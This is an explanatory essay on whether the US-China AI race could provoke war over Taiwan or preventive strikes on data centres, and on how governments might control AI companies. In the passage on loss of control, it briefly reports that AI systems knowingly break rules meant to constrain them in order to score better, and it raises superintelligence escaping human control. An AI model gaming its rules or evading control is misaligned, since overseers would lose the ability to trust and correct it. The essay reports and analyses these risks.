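# Could the AI race lead to war over Taiwan, and would governments take control of leading AI companies?

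## The AI race, Taiwan's chip factories and the forms of government control

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and companies in both countries rely on chips from Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. The developers are mostly private firms. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Both governments increasingly treat these firms' models, and the chips used to build them, as matters of national security.

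### From chip design to data centre

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the "weights") that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly, using enormous quantities of data, until the outputs improve. Almost all of this is simple arithmetic that can run in parallel, so developers use specialised chips with thousands of small arithmetic units and link tens of thousands of them together. Answering users' questions afterwards takes many more chips. Each step up in capability also multiplies the computing power needed, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, so a country short of chips has trouble catching up through ingenuity alone.

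Making the chips takes four main steps. The first is design, which happens largely in the United States. Most well-known chip companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, are "fabless", meaning they design chips but own no factories (Toews, 2023, *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*).

The chips are then made in a factory known as a foundry or "fab", where machines print the circuits in layers onto discs of silicon. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the key printing machines for the most advanced chips. The dominant foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose main plants stand on Taiwan's western coast, about 110 miles from the mainland. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips and does most of that work in Taiwan, though it has started production in Arizona. Toews wrote in 2023 that TSMC made all of the world's advanced AI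 chips, but Huawei now offers Chinese developers its own Ascend chips.

In the third step, packaging, workers and machines cut the discs into separate chips, join them to stacks of fast memory, and seal and test the result. TSMC does much of this in Taiwan, alongside specialist firms. Server assembly then puts the packaged chips onto boards and into racks with power and cooling. Sherry Hsiao's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, lists Taiwanese companies behind AMD's Helios system, including the packagers Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware Precision Industries and the server builders Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform has 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. Fabrication is much harder to move than server assembly, which depends somewhat more on Taiwanese companies than on the island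 itself because the server builders also run plants in other countries.

This concentration is the basis of the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it. In Toews's version, China will not invade because its own economy needs the chips, and other powers will defend Taiwan because their economies need them too. He calls this a theory and says it is not a guarantee.

### Taiwan's status and the ways Beijing could apply force

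The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan. Lissner and Rapp-Hooper, in *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan*, trace the dispute to 1949, when the Communists founded the People's Republic on the mainland and Chiang Kai-shek moved the government of the Republic of China to the island. The United States still recognised Chiang's government as China's, and signed a mutual defence treaty with it in 1954. On January 1, 1979, President Jimmy Carter ended the alliance and recognised Beijing. An angry Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, still in force, which requires the United States to provide Taiwan with defensive weapons but does not require American forces to fight. Ronald Reagan's administration added further commitments, the Six Assurances, in 1982.

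The United States deliberately does not say whether its forces would defend Taiwan. This policy, called strategic ambiguity, is meant to make Beijing plan for American intervention without letting Taipei count on it. Presidents have departed from the policy in both directions. Joe Biden said publicly that he would defend the island. In May 2026, Donald Trump called it a "very good bargaining chip" in dealings with Beijing, and a few days later his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told senators that policy had not changed. By the Chinese account, Trump said when he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19 that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that the White House had issued no account of its own, and that the words match Washington's old formula and fall short of the "opposes" that Beijing has sought. Polls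 over the past five years, reported in Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*, show that roughly half of Taiwanese people expect American soldiers to come if China invades.

The most familiar possibility is an invasion, in which China would land troops to take the island. In a blockade, which international law treats as an act of war, China's navy and air force would stop ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan. A quarantine would look milder because the coast guard would make the stops, and Beijing would present its inspections as ordinary customs enforcement in waters it regards as its own. Some cargo would get through and nobody would need to fire a shot, so Washington would have to decide whether to go to war over a customs inspection. Lissner and Rapp-Hooper warn that China is developing ways to pressure the island without starting a war. Even if the chip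 factories were undamaged, a long blockade or a strict quarantine could halt production, because the factories need a constant inflow of materials and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel.

### Export controls from 2022 to late 2026

Export controls are government limits on what companies may sell abroad. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said the controls target chips "critical for military advantage". The rules have changed almost every year since. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the government tightened them in 2023, after Nvidia had designed products to fall just below the performance limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, and that May the Trump administration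 declined to enforce it.

After that decision, companies headquartered in China still needed a licence to buy advanced chips wherever they operated, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. But data centres in places such as Singapore could buy the chips without one and rent Chinese companies access to them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

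Washington also loosened its limits on direct chip sales to China. In late 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) describes the formal change from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips passed through the United States on the way to China so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, the Commerce Department approved licences for nearly 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese firms between December 2025 and May 2026, but it is unclear how many shipped.

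Policy swung back in November 2026, amid a scandal over an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese agent. A rule that took effect on November 19 does several things at once, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets them out:

- Anyone supplying chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold works out at roughly 750 H200s. Data centres already providing such access have 90 days to get a licence, which runs to mid-February 2027.
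- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exemption for American-headquartered users that file monthly reports.
- Foundries and packagers face stricter checks on chips that Chinese companies design themselves.

The last of these directly affects Taiwan. TSMC and its South Korean competitor Samsung halted some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, according to a Financial Times report that the Korea JoongAng Daily cites.

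Nvidia stopped sending H200s to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents this as the end of the arrangement, which may be premature. The acting chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was final, according to a Reuters report that izvestia.kiev.ua carried in Ukrainian as *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. Beijing had already been limiting imports of the chip to reduce its dependence on American technology. As of late November 2026, the written rules are tighter than they have been for some time, but how many chips reach Chinese firms will depend on licensing decisions nobody can yet predict.

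### The race, and how far ahead the United States is

American companies are clearly ahead on tests of publicly released models. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Index points don't convert neatly into time, so analysts usually ask how long ago an American model did as well as the best Chinese one does today. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven. Epoch AI, a research institute, also found a gap of six to seven months between two particular models, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates probably draw on much the same benchmark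 data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Mozilla's September estimate was lower, at three to six months for models that anyone can download, which most leading Chinese models are.

China's lag of about half a year is surprisingly small, given that the United States has roughly 16 times its AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. This is partly because Chinese developers can learn from published methods. American companies also accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several Chinese labs deny relying on it. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could widen to nine months as American firms guard their models more closely and the new chip rules start to have an effect, but it published this forecast when the rules were only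 days old.

The goal of the race between the two countries is less clear. Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but when Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, no one had a clear answer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is yet determined to race towards the most extreme form of the technology.

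Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues use a stricter definition, comparing AI with the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI, because AI systems that can do AI research could help build better successors, which would then do the same. If so, a lead of a few months might become very valuable. It might even give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all other states and keep doing so. Whether any lead in AI could do this is disputed.

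A rival that feared such an outcome might consider striking first. A preventive attack aims to stop an adversary from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. A preemptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. An attack on a data centre to stop superintelligence would normally be preventive. Such attacks are tempting because of a commitment problem. A state about to become much stronger may sincerely promise restraint, but nothing can hold it to the promise once it has the strength. A proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) tries to use the threat of attack to create stability. Under MAIM, no state would make a bid for AI dominance, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

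### Degrees of government control

Governments can control companies to different degrees. The lightest form is a duty to report, such as the monthly filings required by the November chip rule. Licensing is stronger because officials can refuse permission or charge for it, as Washington did with the tariff on H200s. A government can also use its buying power to write conditions into contracts. Compulsion goes further. The Defense Production Act, an American law of 1950, lets the president direct some production and require companies to put government orders ahead of others. A government can go further still by taking shares in a company, with or without a say in how it is run. The strongest form of control is to own the company or operate it outright, which is nationalization in the strict sense.

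Much of the argument is about the middle of this range, "soft nationalization", in which a government exerts power over a private company's decisions through contracts, access rules, equity stakes or threats, without taking ownership. This makes formal ownership a poor guide to who makes the decisions. The control can be quite informal. A newspaper column reproduced in Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* claims that the White House put Huang back in charge of Nvidia within weeks of his resignation. If that is right, a president influenced who runs one of the world's most valuable companies without owning any of it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering banning Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries for their advanced chips.

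Two questions remain. Could the race lead to military conflict, above all over Taiwan, or to an attack meant to keep the United States from gaining a decisive lead? And will governments that see AI as decisive seize the leading companies, or control them by lesser means? These questions are hard to separate because outsiders cannot easily tell a company's product from a state's weapon. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A foreign government trying to judge the danger will therefore look for other signs, and one of the more visible is who directs the company.

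## The view that a rival would attack to prevent a decisive AI lead

Some analysts think the most dangerous time in the AI race would come shortly before one side won it, because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known case for this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They coined the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance if one gets under way. They also expect the fear of sabotage to discourage anyone from making such a bid, which would result in a tense peace.

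### Why a rival is in danger whether or not the leader keeps control

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that the United States should race far enough ahead to negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. As Rendall and colleagues point out, he seemed to assume that China would let this happen without launching a preventive war.

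Hendrycks and colleagues think such plans fail because they work only if rivals accept either permanent inferiority or a gamble with their survival, and do nothing about it. If American developers built a superintelligence and kept control of it, Washington would gain a tool that might produce new weapons, crippling cyberattacks or even a defence against China's nuclear missiles, although whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence is disputed. China would then remain an independent power only for as long as Washington allowed it. The argument applies equally well if China leads and the United States is the rival.

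If the developers lost control of a superintelligent system and it pursued goals nobody intended, it would endanger everyone, including people in China who had no say in building it. Rendall and colleagues note that researchers already see AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, to score better on the tasks they were trained to do. These systems are far from superintelligent, so this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, but it makes the worry harder for a foreign government to dismiss.

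The argument gets much of its force from the fact that reducing one of these dangers increases the other. If American researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, Beijing would have less reason to fear an AI escaping human control, but more reason to fear the United States using one against China. Beijing also couldn't count on American caution. Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials in a close race to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind, an attitude they compare with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

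The argument leaves out a less alarming possibility, that the United States keeps control and leaves China alone. A separate and arguably central problem is whether Beijing could rely on that restraint.

### What a rival could do

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range of responses, roughly in order of severity. A government would first spy on its rival to learn what it is building and how close it is to finishing. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to spoil a model's training so that the model turns out worse than expected. If it no longer cared about secrecy, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The most severe responses are physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

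The covert options have a precedent. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Experts disagree about how far it set the programme back, but no war followed.

The milder responses are important to the argument because they make attacking less risky. A government that would never bomb an American data centre might well corrupt a training run if it could deny having done so. But quiet attacks are less likely to stop a rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate one, and a company that finds its training run spoiled can repair the damage and start again. An attacker therefore has to choose between a low-risk attack that may only delay its rival and a more destructive one that could start a war.

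### Why MAIM may already describe the situation

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers and needs no treaty, because advanced AI projects are hard to hide and harder to protect. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, a great deal of electricity and a large staff. Putting the data centre underground would add years of work and huge costs, and would still leave the staff, the software and the power supply exposed. So a state that made a bid for dominance would have to assume that a rival could disable the project before it was finished.

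The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under MAD a country retaliates after it is attacked, but under MAIM a rival has to act before the dangerous AI exists, so someone must decide when an AI project has gone too far. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that AI development has no clear red line comparable to a nuclear attack.

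Hendrycks and colleagues accept that governments would have to maintain the arrangement, and want them to spell out in advance how they would escalate, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend a cautious version of the idea, that capable nations "would likely threaten" to sabotage projects that looked like imminent threats to their survival. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads the original argument as a bolder forecast, that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence, if necessary by striking computing and energy infrastructure. The cautious version is easier to defend because a threat against a project on the verge of success still allows a great deal of ordinary competition,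 including a lead of several months.

The claim that MAIM "already" exists seems too strong. Data centres are vulnerable, but a deterrent works only if the other side knows about the threat and believes it. Hendrycks and colleagues infer that threat mainly from what states could do and would want. If a government kept quiet about its red line, or only worked out where it lay late in the race, its rival might not learn where the line was until after crossing it.

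### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

Sabotage and war would hurt both countries, so a deal looks better. The United States could promise to share the benefits of advanced AI and leave China's government alone, and China could promise not to attack. Political scientists have long puzzled over why states fight when bargains like this are available. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be some way to divide the whole that both would prefer to war.

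*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that two rational governments may fight even when they know everything about each other. Many other explanations of war rely on ignorance, for instance about how strong the other side is. In Powell's model, two parties divide a stream of benefits over time. Neither can bind itself to a future division, because no higher authority can enforce it. Either can use force to secure an expected share of the whole stream, but fighting destroys some of it. The balance of power between them also changes over time.

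To prevent an attack, a state that is weaker now but will soon be stronger has to offer its opponent at least as much as the opponent could win by fighting today. If everything it can hand over now isn't enough, it has to promise further concessions later, when it will no longer need to make them. Its opponent expects this and attacks while the odds are still good. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both states would have preferred a guarantee they could trust.

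*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to an American lead in AI and gives two reasons why AI makes promises especially hard to believe. First, a penalty that looks severe today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and more powerful. Second, leaders and their aims can change, perhaps for the worse as domination comes within reach, so even a sincere promise from one president is weak evidence of what the next will do.

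They doubt that AI could deliver a decisive advantage, but add that a foreign government that believed it could might still attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further and argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

### When an attack pays

A simplified version of Powell's model shows how the decision to attack depends on the odds and costs. Let everything in dispute, now and in the future, be worth 1 in total, and let d, the weight of the future, be the share of that value that lies beyond the present period. If d is 0.95, 0.05 of the value belongs to the present.

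A declining state that attacks now wins with probability p1 and pays a cost c, so on average it gets p1 − c. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it in the present period is everything, which is worth 1 − d. Later on the rising state only has to match what the declining state could get by fighting then. That is p2 − c, where p2 is its later chance of winning, or zero if fighting would leave it worse off than simply giving in. The declining state therefore attacks if

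p1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p2 − c).

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning is 0.40 today and will fall to 0.05, and d is 0.95. If the losses from war are 0.10, attacking is worth 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Waiting is worth only 0.05, because the state would gain nothing by fighting later and so could demand nothing then. The state therefore attacks. If the losses are 0.45, attacking is worth −0.05 and waiting is still worth 0.05, so it waits. With these odds, attacking is better than waiting whenever the losses are below 0.35.

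The declining state attacks at the lower cost even though it will probably lose. It attacks even if its rival offers it everything currently in dispute, because the present is only a small part of what is at stake. This result depends on leaders who look far ahead. At a cost of 0.10, leaders would prefer to enjoy what they had and wait if d, the weight they give the future, were below 0.70.

So far the shift in power is certain, whereas nobody knows whether AI will produce one. Let q be the probability of the shift, and suppose that otherwise the declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.40. At a cost of 0.10, waiting is then worth

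0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − q) × 0.30 = 0.335 − 0.285q.

An attack is worth 0.30, so attacking is the better choice only if q is above about 0.12, or roughly one chance in eight, which is a worryingly low threshold.

However, the result depends heavily on an assumption about which state gains from avoiding the losses of war. The formula gives the entire gain to the rising state. In Powell's own version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the gain, which makes waiting more attractive to it. Powell also measures the losses slightly differently, as the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. The table gives the smallest probability of a shift at which attacking is better than waiting under each version, with the other numbers unchanged.

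| Cost of war | Rising state keeps the gains from peace | Powell's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 0.30 | 0.47 | Never pays |
| 0.45 | Never pays | Never pays |

A state with a decisive advantage would probably dictate terms, as the simplified formula assumes. But if neither country gained such an advantage, they would remain roughly equal and would probably share the gains from peace. With an even split in that case and the rest of the simplified formula unchanged, the threshold is about 0.34 for a cost of 0.10.

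Patell and Guest list three claims that America's adversaries might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to destroy them as independent states. If a government gave each claim an even chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, its q would be 0.125. This is just high enough for an attack under the version of the model most favorable to war, and far too low under the others. Encouragingly, reassuring a government on any one of the three points would lower q.

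Patell and Guest's own model leads to a simpler rule. A rival attacks if the chance that an apparently restrained leader will turn aggressive exceeds the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when that chance is above 10%. But the model assumes that an attack always prevents the danger, which a real attacker could not count on.

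### How speed matters, and what the model omits

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance that China would win a war to stop American superintelligence, and there is no agreed definition of winning. The model is more useful for showing which disagreements affect the conclusion, and the disagreement about speed is one of the most important.

In Powell's analysis, war depends on how far power shifts in a single period compared with what the two sides save by not fighting. When states care enough about the future, they fight if the shift multiplied by (1 − c) is greater than c, where c now stands for the fraction that war destroys. A drop from 0.40 to 0.05 in one step is a shift of 0.35. If war destroys 0.10, the product is 0.315, well above 0.10, so war follows. If the same drop came in seven equal steps, each would give only 0.045, and the declining state would never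 have good reason to attack. It would end up just as weak, but it could strike new bargains along the way.

For AI, the danger of preventive war therefore depends on how fast superintelligence would follow AGI. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for governments to adapt, but they also take seriously an "intelligence explosion", in which self-improving AI carries one state far ahead before others can respond. Someone who expects gradual progress can accept Powell's whole argument and still think preventive war unlikely.

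The model's biggest omission here is that the rising state has a choice. In the example above, power shifts as it might when one economy outgrows another, but a government can decide whether to attempt superintelligence, and it can slow down or stop. MAIM relies on this choice to turn a reason for attacking into a reason for peace. The commitment problem explains why a rival's threat to attack might be believable, and the leader, believing it, holds back. If several private companies are close to the same breakthrough, though, a government may not have enough control to hold them back.

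In the model, war also has only two outcomes, total victory and total defeat, and victory removes the threat for good. An attack on data centres would more likely cause a delay, and the attacker might have to repeat it every year or two against an angry and better prepared enemy. Spies could make the attack unnecessary by stealing enough to keep the gap small. China would also have to consider how US allies would react.

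The model's treatment of the attacker's losses is a more serious problem. A value of 0.10 might suit a covert cyberattack, but a nuclear exchange could destroy more than the whole prize, in which case even certain victory would not justify an attack. But the model treats being dominated as the worst that can happen to a state that waits. If leaders feared that a runaway AI would kill their population, waiting could be worth less than zero, and they would accept a more dangerous war to prevent that outcome.

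Powell describes another route to war that the example doesn't capture. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war would be cheaper than paying for ever. He thinks President Dwight Eisenhower weighed this option in 1953, when considering the burden of deterring a Soviet Union with a large nuclear force. Eisenhower did not attack, and the United States paid for deterrence for the rest of the Cold War. A country that fell behind in AI might face a similar burden, because it might need expensive new defences each time its rival's systems improved.

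### Misjudgement and the Cuban missile crisis

Real governments would know much less than the ones in Powell's model, and Rendall and colleagues argue that this creates dangers of its own. Because AI capabilities are hard to assess, two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win a war. One might also enter a crisis without realising that its opponent had already hacked into its military networks, and automated weapons could leave its leaders less time to find out. If either side feared that AI might let the other destroy its nuclear forces in a first strike, it could be quicker to use those forces, even if the fear was unfounded.

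More openness about AI projects would make everyone safer if the fear of a decisive lead is exaggerated, but it could make them less safe if the fear is justified. Inspectors sent to check that a data centre was harmless might prove that it was dangerous. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders made concessions to Hitler while they were unsure of his aims and became readier to fight as those aims grew clearer. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues think that a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

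Rendall and colleagues question whether any of this would end in an attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction until it is too late to act. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that seems as harmless as a computer program. Even people who accept the basic logic disagree widely about how likely an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and researchers at RAND, a US think tank, at the low end.

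Rendall and colleagues respond to their own doubts by citing the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's advisers discussed bombing them, but he chose a naval "quarantine" to stop more weapons from arriving, knowing that a clash at sea could lead to nuclear war. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

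The crisis is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state will risk war to prevent an unfavourable shift in power. The shift was much smaller than the one AI might bring, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and would have kept its lead even with the missiles in place. The crisis is much weaker evidence that a state would attack, because Kennedy picked a response that left his opponent time to back down, and the two sides found a bargain. It helped that missiles are large enough for American planes to photograph the sites as Soviet crews dismantled them, whereas a government that promised to abandon a superintelligence project could keep a copy of the model on a few hard drives.

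## The view that a preventive attack is unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, have made the fullest case that fear of a rival's AI project would rarely be enough on its own to make a government attack it. In their working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they leave aside whether AGI is technically possible and ask what would follow politically if progress towards it continued. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion but refers to preventive "attacks" in some places where the working paper had "war". The wider term is useful because a country might carry out a cyberattack or a single air raid without a war following.

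### The four variables in RAND's framework

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the published study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He writes that the study's framework has four variables, the first of which is the shift in power that leaders expect. As in Powell's model, a large and sudden shift gives them more reason to attack, and so does a lasting one. For AGI, much depends on diffusion, the spread of the technology through an economy and its armed forces. If AGI diffused slowly, a country that was behind would have time to catch up.

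In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), RAND researcher Karl Mueller assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and that major economies and militaries will then need more than a few years to absorb it. AGI may arrive sooner, but the second assumption matters more here because a rival that still has years to respond has less reason to risk a preventive attack.

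The likelihood of an attack also depends on how well it would work. Mueller's list of targets includes data centres, power plants, chip foundries and the people who build the models. The methods he describes include missiles, sabotage and assassination, and states have used or considered nearly all of them against nuclear programmes. AGI is a difficult target because much of what an attacker wants to destroy is knowledge.

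Leaders also have to weigh the risks of attacking, above all retaliation and general war. In the case of AI, these risks depend largely on whether the attack is covert or open.

The last variable is how inevitable conflict seems. A leader who expects the stronger rival to attack, or to make intolerable demands, has less to lose by striking first. China's leaders may not expect either. Mueller suggests they might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to copy the results through espionage and put the technology to better use. Bombing the companies would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

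These variables multiply, so a low value for one can offset a high value for another. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will use AGI to take everything the country has, and that an attack would remove a quarter of this danger. The attack is then worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, or an eighth of everything at stake, and makes sense only if the expected loss from attacking is smaller than that. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how leaders could be terrified and still hold back. It also suggests that RAND's reassuring conclusion applies better to war than to sabotage, since a hacking operation with an expected loss of 0.01 would easily be worth it.

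The study finds the risk highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country to develop it. Even then, they would have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that ruined them anyway.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This makes sense given the four variables. A government that already has AGI doesn't have to guess what the technology can do, as one trying to prevent a rival's breakthrough would. AGI might also make that government's attack more effective and its territory easier to defend. If American companies reached AGI first, the United States might therefore have the most reason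 to attack, and the target might be a Chinese project that was about to catch up.

Because so much depends on beliefs, Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become could make leaders more willing to attack, but not telling them seems crazy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence for the first worry. It reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, though not necessarily a military one.

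### Recognising the moment to attack

Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney see the lack of a clear red line as a weakness of MAIM. The line is unclear partly because American companies might approach superintelligence in steps that each looked too small to justify a war. They might also train models across many sites or in concealed data centres.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised similar doubts in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he finds it hard to imagine that intelligence on a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

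In a reply posted under Wildeford's article, a contributor to the original MAIM paper suggests a more definite red line: thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. The contributor expects this process to take months, which would give a rival time to discover and sabotage it.

This partly answers the objection, because it gives governments something specific to look for and to discuss in advance. But AI systems already do some of the research at leading companies, so full automation might also arrive gradually. From outside, a data centre running automated researchers would look much like one serving customers. A rival would probably need spies inside the company to tell them apart.

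In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looks for ways to repair the proposal. He starts from a 2023 call by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with members willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Both the moratorium and MAIM work only if there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect, and if stopping a project at that level prevents superintelligence. To meet those conditions, governments would probably have to draw the line well before research was fully automated and let inspectors track the chips. That could answer the objection about visibility, but the result would look more like an arms-control treaty than the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues think already exists.

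Uncertainty doesn't always make leaders cautious, though. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states can't tell what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. This is hard to reconcile with the RAND framework, in which rapid change increases the pressure to attack. Both effects may be real, since rapid change gives leaders more to fear and poor information makes them more likely to misjudge the threat. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competing companies have good reasons to keep secrets.

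### How much time an attack would buy

A missile can destroy a data centre, but the company that owns it can keep copies of its models at other sites, and most of its researchers would probably be elsewhere. Wildeford points out that companies could rebuild what they lost or move training to another site. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

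The number of targets may be less of an obstacle than Mazarr suggests. An attacker trying to stop a single training run might need to hit only a few sites. But the company could then restart the run on chips that had been serving customers, so a small attack would probably cause only a short delay. Even a very large attack on computing power might delay superintelligence by only a few years.

In a close race, however, a delay of a year or two could matter a great deal. American companies lead Chinese ones by roughly six months. If an attack set American companies back twelve months and the United States did not retaliate, China would lead by about six months. If the United States then did the same to China, it would regain its original lead, and both countries would have lost a year. So the short delay is a strong argument against attacking only if the victim can retaliate in kind. Even without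 retaliation, an attack would do China some harm, because its developers learn a great deal from American models.

There are two opposite proposals for making an attack less likely. The first, from Burdette and Demelash, is for AI companies to use dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no single strike could cripple them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this into a strategy for the United States. Washington would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever military capabilities its rivals got from AI, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace.

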